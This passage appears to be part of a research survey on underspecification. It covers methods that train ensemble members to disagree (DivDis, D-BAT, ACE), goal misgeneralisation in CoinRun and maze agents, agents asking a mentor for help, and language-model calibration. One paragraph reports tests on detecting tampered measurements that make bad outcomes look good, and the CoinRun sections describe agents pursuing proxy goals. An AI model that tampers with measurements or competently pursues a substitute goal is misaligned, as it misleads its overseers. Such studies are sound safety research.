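Ensembles did not solve the problem, because if every member learns to read the digit, they will all agree about an image of a 0 joined to a truck, where they should differ. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained each new member on features that the earlier ones had not used. This made the ensemble more robust to random noise in the images, which is a milder test than a conflict between two features.

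### A smile with the wrong word on it

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, calls the general problem model splintering, which happens when the features used to define a concept or goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said there may be one sensible extension or several. A car painted a new colour is still a car, but the everyday idea of temperature has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

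His main example uses photographs of faces. In training, every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. The classifier then has to label a smiling face marked SAD. The training data don't show whether its makers wanted it to recognise emotions or read text, so a good learner would produce a classifier for each and ask which one they meant.

Aligned AI turned this into a benchmark called HappyFaces. A method is given the labelled faces and unlabelled faces in all four combinations of word and expression, and must produce one classifier for the word and one for the expression. The score is the average accuracy of the two on a balanced test set. If both classifiers relied on the word, the score would be 75 per cent, because the word classifier would always be right and the expression classifier would be right half of the time.

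The task gets harder as conflicting faces become rarer among the unlabelled ones. The mix rate r measures how common they are. For two rules C₁ and C₂, it is the probability that they give different answers to a new input:

r = P(C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x)).

At a mix rate of zero, the rules agree on every unlabelled picture, so these methods can't find the second one. At launch, Aligned AI's best method needed 10 per cent of the faces to be conflicting to get both classifiers above 90 per cent.

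Armstrong gives the example of classifying images that show either one 0 above another or one 1 above another. People see two possible rules, one based on the top digit and one on the bottom digit, but hundreds of features could be used, including the upper left curve of either 0. The unlabelled data show which of these features matter. If they contain many images of a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but if they contain digits with mismatched left and right halves, a different distinction is useful.

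### Three ways to train for disagreement

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all train their members to label the old pictures correctly and to disagree about new ones. They minimise

(each member's loss on the labelled data) + λ × (a penalty on the unlabelled data),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in the penalty. Below, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that two members give to the answer "happy" for the same face.

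DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses one network with several output layers, called heads, that share the same internal features. Its penalty is the mutual information between two heads' answers a and b on the new pictures:

Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where the sum covers every pair of answers. This is zero when the answers are statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to the first one on new pictures still relies on the same feature. They also add a term that keeps each head's proportion of "happy" answers near an expected value. Otherwise a head could lower the penalty by giving every new picture the same label.

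D-BAT comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. It uses separate networks and trains them one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way, and the second has the penalty

−log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

added up over the new pictures. The expression in square brackets is the probability of disagreement if each member picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The penalty is therefore lowest when the members confidently disagree about every new picture. Rejectron, the algorithm for arbitrary test inputs, searches for its second rule in much the same way.

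ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, comes from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It trains the heads to disagree on only part of the new data. The user chooses a share b, which should be no higher than the true mix rate. With two heads and N new pictures, the basic version repeats these steps:

1. For each new picture, it calculates p₁(1 − p₂), the probability that only head 1 answers "happy", and (1 − p₁)p₂, the probability that only head 2 does.
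2. It selects the k = bN/2 pictures with the highest first value and the k pictures with the highest second value.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log p₁ − log(1 − p₂) over the first group and the average of −log(1 − p₁) − log p₂ over the second.

The heads therefore become more certain about the pictures on which they already differ most. The remaining new pictures do not affect the loss. In the main experiments, Daniels and colleagues raise b gradually from zero, so that the heads start with the clearest cases.

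Suppose there are 100 new faces, each with a word printed on it. The word matches the expression on 90 of them, of which 45 smile and have the word HAPPY and 45 don't smile and have the word SAD. Another five smile but have the word SAD, and five don't smile but have the word HAPPY, so the mix rate is 10 per cent. Ideally, one member would learn to classify faces by the word and the other by the expression, so they would give different answers for those ten faces.

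Under DivDis, this ideal pair has a penalty of about 0.53 bits. A pair that disagreed about 50 faces could have a penalty of zero, so training pushes the heads to disagree about some 40 faces on which the word and expression match. D-BAT pushes the two members to disagree about all 100 faces. Its penalty rises by about 3.9 for each face on which both members are 99 per cent sure of the same answer, but by only 0.02 for each face on which they are 99 per cent sure of opposite answers.

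If b is 10 per cent, ACE selects ten faces. For the ideal pair, these are exactly the ten conflicting faces, and the penalty is close to zero. If b is 50 per cent, ACE selects 50 faces, at least 40 of which contain no conflict.

Daniels and colleagues worked out when the correct pair of rules achieves the lowest possible penalty under each method.

| Method | The penalty is lowest when | The correct pair achieves this if |
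|---|---|---|
| DivDis | The members' answers are independent | The two features are independent in the new data, which means a mix rate of 50% if both are evenly balanced |
| D-BAT | The members disagree about everything | The mix rate is 100% |
| ACE | The members confidently disagree about the chosen share | Each kind of conflict is at least as common as its part of that share |

The figure for DivDis changes when the features are unbalanced. If 90 per cent of new faces smile and 90 per cent carry the word HAPPY, independence implies a mix rate of only 18 per cent. Meeting the condition in the table also doesn't guarantee success. For example, ordinary training has no penalty, so the correct pair minimises its loss, but so does a pair in which both members rely on the word.

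### Choosing the intended rule

Once the members have learned different rules, a few labels can show which one the designer meant. For example, if someone labels a smiling face "happy" even though the word SAD is written on it, the label shows that the classifier should go by the expression. Lee and colleagues request labels for the new pictures on which the heads' predictions differ most, then keep the head that gets the most right.

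They tested this on the photographs of waterbirds and land birds, after removing every exception so that bird and background always matched in the training data, which is called a complete spurious correlation. The test measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using labels to choose the better member of an ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0 per cent, because labels can't select a rule that neither member has learned.

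For the pictures that joined a digit and a vehicle, one label was enough to find the better head. A person could also choose without new labels by looking at which part of a training picture each head used, since one used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, did something similar with the tank story. They rebuilt its biased training set with real pictures, and their first classifier made the same mistake as the one in the story. Their method then found a second hypothesis, and the two new pictures on which it differed most from the first were enough to show that it was about tanks. The demonstration is encouraging, but it covers only one dataset and gives no accuracy figures.

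### What happens when the mix rate varies

Daniels and colleagues tested all three methods on six datasets with complete spurious correlations.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Feature that always matched it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Toy grid | One coordinate of a point | The other coordinate |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Type of clothing | Handwritten digit |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Car or truck | Handwritten digit |
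| Waterbirds-CC | Type of bird | Background |
| CelebA-CC | Hair colour | Gender |
| MultiNLI-CC | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words |

The researchers set the mix rate of the unlabelled data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and trained ACE with b at either 0.1 or 0.5. The score was the gain in accuracy on both features over ordinary training. They used the test labels to match each head to a feature, so the experiment measured whether the pair of heads contained the right rules, assuming that somebody could tell them apart.

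ACE with b = 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With b = 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that. DivDis had its best results at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as the theory predicts, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from these values. D-BAT's typical results were low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it performs poorly when neither feature is much simpler than the other, because its first network may then learn a mixture of the two.

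In an independent study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already found the same pattern for the two older methods. They varied how often digits and vehicles conflicted, and accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from each method's best.

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds data, in which a few training pictures break the correlation. The figures are percentages, and those for the worst group include the spread between runs.

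| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| ACE, b = 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, b = 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by nearly 20 points with the better setting, but by under three points with the other, which is well within the spread between runs. ACE's lead over DivDis on the worst group was also too small to mean much, but ACE was far better at learning the background as a separate rule.

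The choice of b matters, and a user without labels for the new data won't know the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several values of b and choosing the highest one before the loss on held-out data rises sharply. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on real photographs, but they had used test results to decide what counted as a sharp rise.

In some applications the designer knows more about how the hypotheses can conflict. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on language models that had to tell whether an outcome was good or only looked good because somebody had tampered with the measurements. About 10 per cent of the cases with unreliable measurements involved such tampering. Tampering could only make bad outcomes look good, so when the two heads disagreed, the intended head was the one that answered "bad". On a dataset about a diamond in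 a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method, which can also learn from cases where the measurements contradict one another. On a second dataset, of generated stories, ACE did less well than that method but clearly beat the simpler baselines.

### More members and different data

Adding more members may not help when two miss the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues increased the number from two to five and found no meaningful improvement. On the birds with a complete spurious correlation, D-BAT's best member scored 57.1 per cent on the worst group regardless of the number of members. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few.

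They also proved that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For 1,000 unlabelled pictures with two possible answers, there can be 1,999 rules that all fit the training data, even though any two agree on at most half of the pictures and none is right about more than half. To do better, the training method must already favour rules of roughly the right kind. Replacing the best combination of network design and earlier training with the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 points in their standard tests.

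The choice of unlabelled data also matters. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on the joined digits and vehicles, where ordinary training scored 50 per cent. D-BAT reached 73.3 per cent when the unlabelled pictures came from the test distribution, but only 58 per cent when those pictures showed other things, such as frogs and cats, in place of the cars and trucks.

Labelled data from several places could also help, if the misleading feature behaves differently in each. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the feature behaves the same way in all of them, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the intended feature. A few very different sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

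Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, applied the same idea to networks that keep adjusting while in use. These networks have no labels for the new data, so they change some of their weights to make their predictions more confident. Five runs on blurred photographs ended with almost identical confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. Averaging the predictions of several copies raised mean accuracy from 38.4 to 47.2 per cent. The copies tended to adapt in similar ways, and adding a penalty for similar predictions raised mean accuracy further, to 54.8 per cent. The gains were smaller over all 15 kinds of image damage, where accuracy rose from 60.6 per cent with one network to 63.4 per cent with the diverse set.

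### Flagging the cases where members differ

A system could also keep all its members, answer when they agree and flag the input when they differ. This is closer to the version-space learner and needs no labels in advance. Most experiments with DivDis and ACE do not measure this use directly, because they score how well each head, or the chosen head, follows a particular rule.

Those scores allow a rough estimate of how often a system that flagged disagreements between the heads would be wrong. On the original Waterbirds data, ACE's heads were wrong about the bird in 7.2 per cent of test pictures and about the background in 9.3 per cent. With two possible answers, comparing the heads gives the wrong signal only when exactly one is mistaken, so the system would wrongly flag or wrongly pass at most 16.5 per cent of the pictures. That could still be a serious problem if conflicts are rare, because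 most flags might be false alarms.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested uncertainty directly by training pairs of networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then showing them artificial blends of the two digits, including some that exaggerated the difference between them. Deep ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the digits. D-BAT, which had used the digits 2 to 9 as its unlabelled data, was also uncertain about strange images far from that boundary.

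In a second test, ensembles of four networks learned five categories of object and then classified pictures from a different collection. Deep ensembles assigned many of these unfamiliar pictures to a known category with a probability above 90 per cent, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 70 per cent. Accuracy on the known categories was similar, at 91.2 per cent for D-BAT and 92 per cent for deep ensembles.

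These tests mainly assess out-of-distribution detection, the flagging of inputs that do not resemble the training data. A smiling face marked SAD is a different problem, because the smile and the word are both familiar and only their combination is new.

Members can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the intended concept. Daniels and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of ACE, since the heads may use any unrelated feature of the new data as long as they label the old data correctly. For example, if some people in the new pictures wear hats, one head could learn to reverse its answer whenever it detects a hat. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a similar failure in D-BAT that can occur when telling new pictures from old ones is easier than learning a second useful feature. The second network can then copy the first on old pictures and contradict it on new ones.

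This matters more for flagging uncertain cases than for choosing a rule. With a few labels, the designer could identify and discard the head that responds to hats. But a system that abstained whenever its heads differed would flag faces with hats. If both heads otherwise relied on the word, they would agree on a bareheaded smiling face marked SAD, and the system would confidently misjudge its expression.

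All three methods also need a collection of unlabelled new cases before they can train for disagreement. The coffee robot could use these methods if it had pictures of many cluttered kitchens, some with vases on the worktop. If the first vase it ever sees is already in front of its arm, it has had no such pictures to train on, and it will notice the ambiguity only if its existing hypotheses happen to differ about vases.

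## Do trained agents notice when two regularities come apart?

Even without training for disagreement, an agent might show signs of doubt when two things that always occurred together no longer do. Researchers have looked for such signs mainly in CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand wall during training, and have found few.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. It gets a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting its network to favour those that led to reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ignored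 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. This differs from a loss of skill, where the agent dies or gets stuck. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if it were moving without one. When the reward is low but the path looks goal-directed, the agent has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07.

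Agents behaved similarly in other games. Agents that always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Agents rewarded for opening chests in levels where keys were scarce collected far more keys than they could use once keys were plentiful. In a third game, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so they usually followed colour over shape.

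The CoinRun agents' behaviour fits at least two mistaken goals, reaching the wall and moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the end wall permeable. The agents reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, its estimates did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the critic had learned a different rule from the part of the agent that chooses actions. Comparing the two still wouldn't have exposed the mistake about the coin, because neither rule depended on the coin.

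More varied training levels largely prevent goal misgeneralisation. It fell sharply when the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, however, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels adversarially also helps, because this can favour levels in which the true goal and its substitute conflict. These remedies don't show whether an agent would notice an ambiguity that its designers had missed.

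### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this by letting a CoinRun agent ask for help. They trained a "weak" agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an "expert", standing in for a human supervisor, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels with the coin placed randomly. At each time step, it could choose its own action or ask the expert to choose one.

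The game did not penalise asking for help, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, the researchers recorded the percentage of steps on which the agent asked, and judged a method better if its agent got more coins at the same percentage.

The researchers began with the probabilities the agent gives to its possible actions. The network computes these from raw scores called logits. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent might be unsure what to do and so spread its probabilities over several actions. The researchers tried five measures of this uncertainty.

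| Signal | The agent asks for help when |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Its most likely action has a low probability |
| Maximum logit | Its highest-scoring action has a low score |
| Sampled probability | The action it has just drawn at random has a low probability |
| Sampled logit | The action it has just drawn has a low score |
| Entropy | Its probabilities are widely spread over the actions |

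Suppose the agent gives running right a probability of 70 per cent, jumping 20 per cent and waiting 10 per cent, and then samples "jump". The maximum probability is 70 per cent, the probability of the sampled action is 20 per cent, and the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is about 1.16 bits.

The researchers set the threshold for a low maximum probability using percentiles from the training levels. For example, if the agent asked whenever its maximum probability fell below the 20th percentile, it would ask on about 20 per cent of training steps. On the new levels, each threshold led to requests on almost the same percentage of steps as in training, so moving the coin hardly changed how often the agent was unsure.

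The agent collected more coins with each of the five signals than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely. No signal was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may detect, on reaching the wall, that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. But in training, an agent that reached the wall also touched the coin, which ended the level, so it never had to act at a wall without a coin. A simpler possibility is that its action probabilities there are spread out because of this lack of training, even if it doesn't detect that the coin is missing.

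An agent's action probabilities indicate doubt about its goal only indirectly. An agent that has learned only to move right can be certain about its next step even as it passes above the coin. Even an agent unsure whether its goal was to reach the coin or to move right would have no reason to hesitate while the coin was ahead, since it should keep going right in either case.

### Looking for strange images

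The researchers next tried to detect the misplaced coin directly with Deep SVDD, an anomaly-detection method that trains a network to map familiar inputs to points inside the smallest possible sphere. A new input's anomaly score depends on its point's distance from the centre, and the agent asks for help when the score is above a threshold. The researchers tried two kinds of input: the raw image of the game, and the weak agent's internal features, which are the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network, from which it computes its action.

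The version with internal features did better than the five signals from the action probabilities. The version with raw images was barely better than them, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

The researchers then compared all these methods with asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking clearly beat the action-based signals and did about as well as anomaly detection. It spreads requests over the whole level, so the expert can often steer the agent towards the coin before the agent has passed it. Anomaly detection on the internal features also spread its requests over the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between these requests and the appearance of a coin, so its good results don't show that it detected the conflict.

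### What the agent's features leave out

Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies directly on the test levels to find out how much better a method could do. At each step, a reference policy decides whether the weak agent or the expert acts. Such policies are impractical because a designer seldom has access to the conditions an agent will meet, but they show how well a method could do with a given kind of information. One policy received the raw image, and the other the weak agent's internal features.

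| Information the policy received | Asked when a coin was visible | Asked when no coin was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Weak agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Both policies got far more coins than any earlier method. The policy with the raw image had learned to call the expert when a coin appeared and leave everything else to the weak agent. The policy with the internal features called the expert near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in the test levels lay on ledges, so a policy could score very well by getting the expert's help there, even if it could not detect coins. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system has noticed a conflict.

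Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin. Running right earned nearly all the available reward in training, so the network gained little by tracking a coin that was always at the end. This would explain why signals from inside the agent failed. An agent must represent two regularities to notice when they no longer coincide. If its features contain "right" but not "coin", it can't distinguish a coin in the middle of a level from ordinary ground.

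The evidence for this is indirect, though. The second reference policy could have ignored information about the coin because ledges were an easier guide, just as the weak agent ignored it because direction was easier. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the internal features whether a coin is visible. Langosco and colleagues also found that even agents whose training coins were always at the end picked up misplaced coins somewhat more often than if the coins had been invisible, which suggests that these agents could detect coins to some extent. Their features may have encoded the coin too weakly to affect behaviour much or to set off an alarm.

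If the conflict is visible in the image but not in the agent's features, the designer has to get the missing information elsewhere. Unlabelled examples of the new cases can help, as with networks trained to disagree. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had collected images but no rewards from 50 test levels got the coin in 71.7 per cent of further levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent.

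### Asking after a long time without success

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin, Plaut and others. The follow-up changed an important rule so that once the agent asks for help, the expert, now called a mentor, keeps control until the end of the level. Plaut argues that this suits high-stakes applications, where the mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

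The two best methods were simple. One used the maximum-probability signal from the earlier experiment. The other was a heuristic in which the agent asks for help with a small fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including Deep SVDD and an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand it to the mentor.

The heuristic is the same rule that served as the random baseline in 2024, but with a permanent handover it works as a kind of timer. If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked by step t is

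1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

With q at 1 per cent, this probability is 18 per cent after 20 steps, 63 per cent after 100 and 87 per cent after 200. An agent that happens to run into the coin early usually finishes without help, while one that has missed it and is stuck at the wall will almost certainly get help eventually. The mentor can then go back for the coin. Although the rule doesn't examine any images, it concentrates help on the levels where the agent is failing.

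The permanent handover may also explain why the maximum-probability signal did so much better in the second experiment. A late request was now enough to rescue the level, whereas in the first experiment an agent that asked at the wall got one step of help at a time. The signal could have improved without the agent noticing the coin any earlier.

None of the methods was more than moderately successful. They are also hard to compare on this test, because an agent that always runs right collects many coins by accident, and average rewards ranged only from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10.

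Plaut points out a more serious limitation, which is that the timer works only because reaching the wall does no harm. An agent can pursue the wrong goal, fail to get its reward and still ask for help in time. He suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. The coffee robot already faces this problem, since it may have broken the vase by the time it has worked for unusually long without success. Guarantees for learners that ask a mentor usually depend on the learner recognising an unfamiliar situation before it acts, which these agents failed to do.

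### Other games and other shifts

CoinRun is one game, so its results might depend on its small yellow coin. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called YRC-Bench, whose 19 environments include mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A novice agent masters the training tasks alone, then meets harder or different tasks with an expert available. It can hand control to the expert and take it back at any step. The study compared 23 methods and trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding whether the novice or the expert should act.

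Unlike the first CoinRun experiment, the benchmark penalises the use of help. Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a novice that lets the expert take every step earns a total reward of about zero. A method's score combines its results over several values of α.

The novice never encounters the expert or the test tasks during training, so there is no obvious way to choose a threshold for asking for help. Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation by training a deliberately weaker novice and using the ordinary novice as its expert on the training tasks. Thresholds that worked for this pair generally also worked in the real test. Methods that used the simulation performed better than the others in 14 of the 19 environments.

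No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with a suitable probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Signals from the novice's action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. In 10 environments, the available methods also did much worse than reference policies trained on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the methods being too simple, since most can only compare one score with one threshold.

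In 15 of the 19 environments, the reference policies again did better with raw observations than with only the novice's internal information. This suggests that training an agent only to do a task doesn't give it much usable information about when it needs help, in line with the diagnosis from CoinRun. But YRC-Bench is mostly about a different problem. Its version of CoinRun varies the difficulty of the levels rather than moving the coin. An agent facing a harder level has the right goal but lacks the skill to reach it, which should be easier to detect from its action probabilities than a mistaken goal.

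### Choosing without hesitation

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) made the conflict between regularities much easier to see. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Colour and shape always went together in training, so an agent could rely on either. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, such as a red ring and a blue cross.

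The main analysis covered 108 agents, some of which learned one goal and others two in succession. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it had reached neither after 200 steps.

The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in training told them how to choose between two objects. Instead, their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

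1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Leaving out near ties, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the agent's choices more than colour did, and crosses had the most influence. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent had followed colour rather than shape, so the feature an agent follows depends on the details of the objects and the training.

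Earlier training also affected which regularities an agent learned later. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on a second goal, even if they were no longer relevant. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned much less about the second goal's new feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the goal is worth a fixed amount.

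Suppose that amount is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies 1, so training adds only 0.5 each to red and ring. An agent that had started with the red ring would have valued ring at 1. The first agent learned half as much about rings because red was already a good guide, and it still values crosses more than rings.

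Something similar seems to have happened with the coin. Once one regularity is enough to earn the reward, training does less to teach the agent a second, so the agent is less able to notice when the two no longer occur together. Brown and Young's full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect another. The model has 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze, and it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases.

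The model has no special response to conflict. It gives "neither object" a fixed value of zero, so the chance of reaching neither is 1/(1 + e^a + e^b) for objects with values a and b. If one object is worth 2 and the other 0, that chance is about 11 per cent. If both are worth 2, the model's closest equivalent to a dilemma, it falls to about 6 per cent. An agent that hesitated between two attractive objects would instead reach neither more often. The model predicted the three outcomes much better than uniform guessing did, though far from perfectly, so hesitation was probably not a large part of the agents' behaviour.

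However, these agents had no way to ask for help, and an agent that reached neither object could just as easily have been lost or uninterested as in doubt. Brown and Young used one kind of small network and trained each agent only once. Their mazes would suit a version of Trinh and colleagues' experiment, because shape and colour both influenced the agents' choices. If an agent didn't ask for help when shape and colour conflicted, it would be harder to explain this by saying that the network had never learned one of the features.

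## Do language models recognise the questions they are unsure of?

A language model can express doubt in words, which the maze agents could not, but it often gives an answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

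The three dates differ, which is a sign that the model lacked the fact, although none of its answers expressed doubt. A model can therefore carry information about its own errors without stating low confidence or abstaining, and researchers test for each of these three separately.

To test whether a model has information about which of its answers are right, researchers give each answer a score and calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the AUROC, is 50 per cent for a useless score and 100 per cent for a perfect one. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right 80 per cent of the time. To test abstention, researchers count how often the model declines questions it should decline, and how often it declines questions it should answer.

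A model can be badly calibrated even if its confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This happens, for example, if it is 90 per cent confident in every right answer and 80 per cent confident in every wrong one. Like average accuracy, calibration can also hide failures on unusual cases. A model that is 99 per cent confident in every answer and gets 1 per cent of them wrong is perfectly calibrated, even if all its errors are on unusual cases.

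In *Can machines be uncertain?*, the philosopher Rosa (2026) makes a related distinction between information that leaves a question open and a system that treats the question as open. For example, someone may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet even though their evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Answer probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as a measure of its confidence. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) examined these probabilities in 14 chat models, using five sets of questions, two wordings of the instructions and nearly 600,000 prompts in all.

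Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not better calibrated. But the models' probabilities still helped predict which answers were right, and the more accurate models' probabilities were generally better predictors.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC of the answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
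| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Plaut and colleagues added a fifteenth model in the 2025 journal version and reached the same conclusions. These models are old now, but the trend suggests that answer probabilities should become more informative as models improve.

Even miscalibrated probabilities can help determine when a model should abstain. Plaut and colleagues used 20 graded questions to choose a cut-off for each model, and counted an answer as an abstention if its probability fell below the cut-off. A right answer scored one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus two. Abstaining in this way raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

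The probabilities were least informative on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out whom a phrase refers to. In one sentence, Neil tells Craig that "he" has to look after the child today because either Neil or Craig did it last time. The average AUROC was 57.9 per cent on WinoGrande and at least 66.6 per cent on each of the other sets, although accuracy on WinoGrande was about average. WinoGrande comes closest to testing ambiguity in this study, but every sentence has an official answer. The other sets mostly test knowledge and reasoning.

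### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Plaut and colleagues cite earlier work led by Saurav Kadavath showing that models at this stage are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that later training, called post-training, distorts this information about uncertainty without erasing it.

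Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining has this effect. The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives 90 per cent to one that is right only 70 per cent of the time. Its average loss is

−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.76.

If an overconfident model that is right 70 per cent of the time lowers its confidence to 70 per cent, its average loss falls to about 0.61, the lowest possible value at that accuracy. Pretraining therefore pushes a model's confidence towards its accuracy.

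Rewarding right answers has a different effect. If the model picks the first answer with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Unless something else prevents it, training on this reward makes the model certain of an answer that is wrong three times in ten. Plots for OpenAI's GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

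Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured overconfidence in four small open models whose developers had released copies from several stages of post-training. Overconfidence is the average probability a model gives its chosen answers minus the share of those answers that are right. In preference training, a model learns which of two responses people or other models prefer. Overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after this stage than after the previous one. Moon compared existing copies instead of training new ones, so other differences between the stages could have contributed to the increase.

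### Sampling competing answers

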